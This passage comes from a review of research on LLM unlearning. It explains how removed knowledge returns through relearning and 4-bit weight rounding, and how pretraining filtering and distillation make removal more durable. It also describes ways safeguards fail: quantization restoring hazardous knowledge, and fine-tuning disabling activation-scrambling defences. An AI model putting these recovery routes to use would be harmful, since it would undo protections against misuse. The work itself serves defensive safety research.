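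Paraphrasing helps only when a fact can be worded in different ways. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studies models of knowledge graphs, which store each fact as a fixed triple of two things and the relation between them. A triple cannot be paraphrased, so the remedy has to change how the model stores the fact. Benign relearning does not always occur. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that knowledge removed by its method, JensUn++, did not return after fine-tuning on the retain set.

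### Knowledge restored by rounding

Unlearned knowledge can return without any new data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, rounded the weights of unlearned models to 4 bits. When the unlearning method also tried to preserve the model's other knowledge, models had kept an average of 21% of what they were meant to forget, and rounding raised this to 83%. In one test on the Harry Potter books, the figure rose from 13% to 89%. Rounding adds no information about the books, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

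The researchers' explanation is that unlearning changes the weights very little. Developers use low learning rates to protect other abilities, often 10⁻⁵ or less, whereas Llama 3 8B was pretrained at a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. Rounding to N bits moves each weight to the nearest multiple of

step = largest weight in the block / 2^(N−1).

If the largest weight is 0.8, the rounding step is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.31, both values round to 0.3 at 4 bits, and the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to 0.31875 and 0.3125, so most of the change survives. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives the same explanation for why 4-bit rounding is more dangerous.

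This explanation is incomplete. If weights are spread evenly between rounding boundaries 0.1 apart, a shift of 0.01 pushes about one in ten across a boundary, and each of those moves by a full 0.1. Rounding therefore leaves the average shift unchanged. The knowledge can return only if a few large, scattered jumps suppress it less well than many small, coordinated changes did.

Larger changes to individual weights seem to help unlearning survive 4-bit rounding. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) concentrates unlearning in a few layers, which pushes a larger share of the edited weights across 4-bit boundaries than methods that spread their changes over the whole model. Zhang and colleagues reduced the recovery of unlearned knowledge by using higher learning rates on selected parts of the model, but the results depended heavily on the settings. A newer method, in *Fast Unlearning at Scale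 via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), kept memorization of the forget set low after 4-bit rounding, so not every method fails this way.

### Testing entanglement by changing the model

Low learning rates are necessary because unlearning tends to damage knowledge that the model should keep. A plausible cause is entanglement, in which the knowledge to be removed and the knowledge to be kept share internal structure. Earlier studies varied the data or the unlearning method, so they could not show whether the model's structure was responsible. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept both fixed and varied the model.

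They trained six models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where biology made up about 3.7% of the text. The aim was for biology to share less structure with other subjects in some models than in others. To achieve this, they used Selective Gradient Masking, which sets aside a small part of each layer for biology, here one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units:

1. On biology articles, only the set-aside part learns.
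2. On a random 10% of other articles, that part is switched off, so the rest of the model learns to manage without it.
3. On the remaining articles, training proceeds as usual.

The researchers trained the six models with this procedure for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training. They used masking only to produce models with different degrees of separation, and did not delete the biology part afterwards.

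To check that it worked, they compared the models' final-layer activations on biology articles with those on other articles. On three measures, longer masking separated the two groups more, with the largest jump between 40% and 60%. As a control, they compared articles on subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, with the remaining non-biology articles. These two groups, which masking treated alike, also separated, but only a quarter to a third as much.

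They then made each model unlearn biology with three methods. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology, concentrating on tokens the model predicts confidently, while also training on the retain set. Weight divergence regularization trains on the retain set and rewards the model for moving far from its original weights. The third method was RMU. The researchers compared the models when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, meaning the typical probability of the correct token had fallen by about a third.

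| Method | Damage to other knowledge in the most separated models, compared with ordinary training | Strength of the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | Clear; models with at least 60% masking form a separate group |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times lower | Weak; the error ranges overlap |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | The damage was very small in every model, and the 20% model did unexpectedly well |

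Damage to subjects close to biology followed the same order for the first two methods but had no clear order for RMU. These subjects were a harder test because the unlearning methods did not include them in the training meant to preserve other knowledge.

The experiment shows that how a model was trained can make unlearning more or less harmful, even when the unlearning data and methods stay the same. It also provides the controlled evidence on entanglement in language models that the Picbreeder comparison could not. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have changed more than entanglement. Another likely change is in where the model stores biology, because the procedure was designed to concentrate it in a small part of the network. This could make biology easier to remove even if the activations overlapped just as much. The experiment also used only one pretrained model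 at each level of masking, as the five repeats varied only the unlearning.

The models are small, and each had a single, well-labelled subject to forget. The developer of a large model would have to choose the subject before pretraining, and nobody knows whether the fourfold difference would hold for a model that size.

The experiment did not test relearning either, and less damage to other knowledge does not imply that biology would be harder to restore. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2026) added a loss during unlearning that pushes the activations for forgotten text away from those for retained text, then retrained the models on 40 of the forgotten TOFU examples. Without the added loss, a model unlearned with SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, went 53% of the way back to its original state in 32 steps. The added loss slowed relearning for SimNPO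 and for a version of gradient ascent. A model unlearned with NPO hardly relearned with or without the added loss.

So separation may make unlearning more durable, but Tang and Khanna found that it only slows relearning. Even without a forget loss, their added loss lowered a measure of how extractable the text meant to be forgotten was, from 0.89 to 0.43, so the slower relearning could come from more thorough forgetting rather than lower entanglement. Repeating the relearning test on Wybitul and colleagues' six models, after equal amounts of unlearning, would help distinguish these explanations.

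### Leaving the data out

The surest way to keep knowledge out of a model's weights is not to train on it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out documents about a sensitive area of biology. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, and in one version they then used a small classifier to decide which of these to remove from the final stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training and did not noticeably reduce the models' other abilities.

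O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change the models' knowledge of the excluded subject. The same fine-tuning quickly disabled safeguards that scrambled an unfiltered model's activations, even though Fan and colleagues had found that activation-scrambling methods withstand unrelated fine-tuning better than output-based ones. Even deliberate retraining on the excluded subject took far longer to overcome filtering than to overcome safeguards added after pretraining.

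The filtered models could still use the excluded information if someone put it in the prompt, and the scrambling methods protected better against this. Filtering may also be less effective against unwanted behaviour than against unwanted knowledge. Maini and colleagues' model, which saw only the safest web pages, complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning than a standard model did. A developer who has already trained a model on the unwanted text would have to train a new one from scratch.

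### Distilling into a fresh model

Lee and colleagues' imitation experiment suggests another way to get rid of the old weights. They used an ordinary unlearning method to make a model forget either Korean or multiplication and division, then trained a new model with random weights to copy the unlearned model's outputs. The new model kept the wanted abilities and relearned the forgotten ones much more slowly than the unlearned model did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

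The result depends on how well the teacher has unlearned. In arithmetic, a teacher unlearned with RMU still solved 6.8% of the problems it was meant to forget and only 62% of the others. A teacher trained to spread its probabilities evenly over possible answers to the problems it was meant to forget solved 1.3% of those and 80% of the others, and its student's unlearning was more durable.

Training a fresh model takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and then repairing them:

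damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random weights.

The weights are unchanged at α = 0, and none of their original values remain at α = 1. β sets the size of the random part. The damaged model then learns from the undamaged one until it recovers at least 95% of the wanted performance or has gone through the pretraining data once. More damage slowed relearning but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computation. The method needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

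The method worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, a finished public model. It slowed the relearning of specialist knowledge but lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88%, and other methods balanced forgetting and general ability about as well. Lee and colleagues think they repaired the model with too little text, only 0.015% of the amount used in pretraining.

The effects of filtering and distillation probably last because neither method relies on weights that once held the knowledge. Ordinary unlearning starts from those weights and changes them only slightly. Filtered and distilled models can still learn the missing material if trained on it, as the English-only model eventually learned Korean. But they learn it slowly, which suggests that the knowledge was removed. Ordinary unlearning seems only to suppress knowledge, since the model recovers it quickly.
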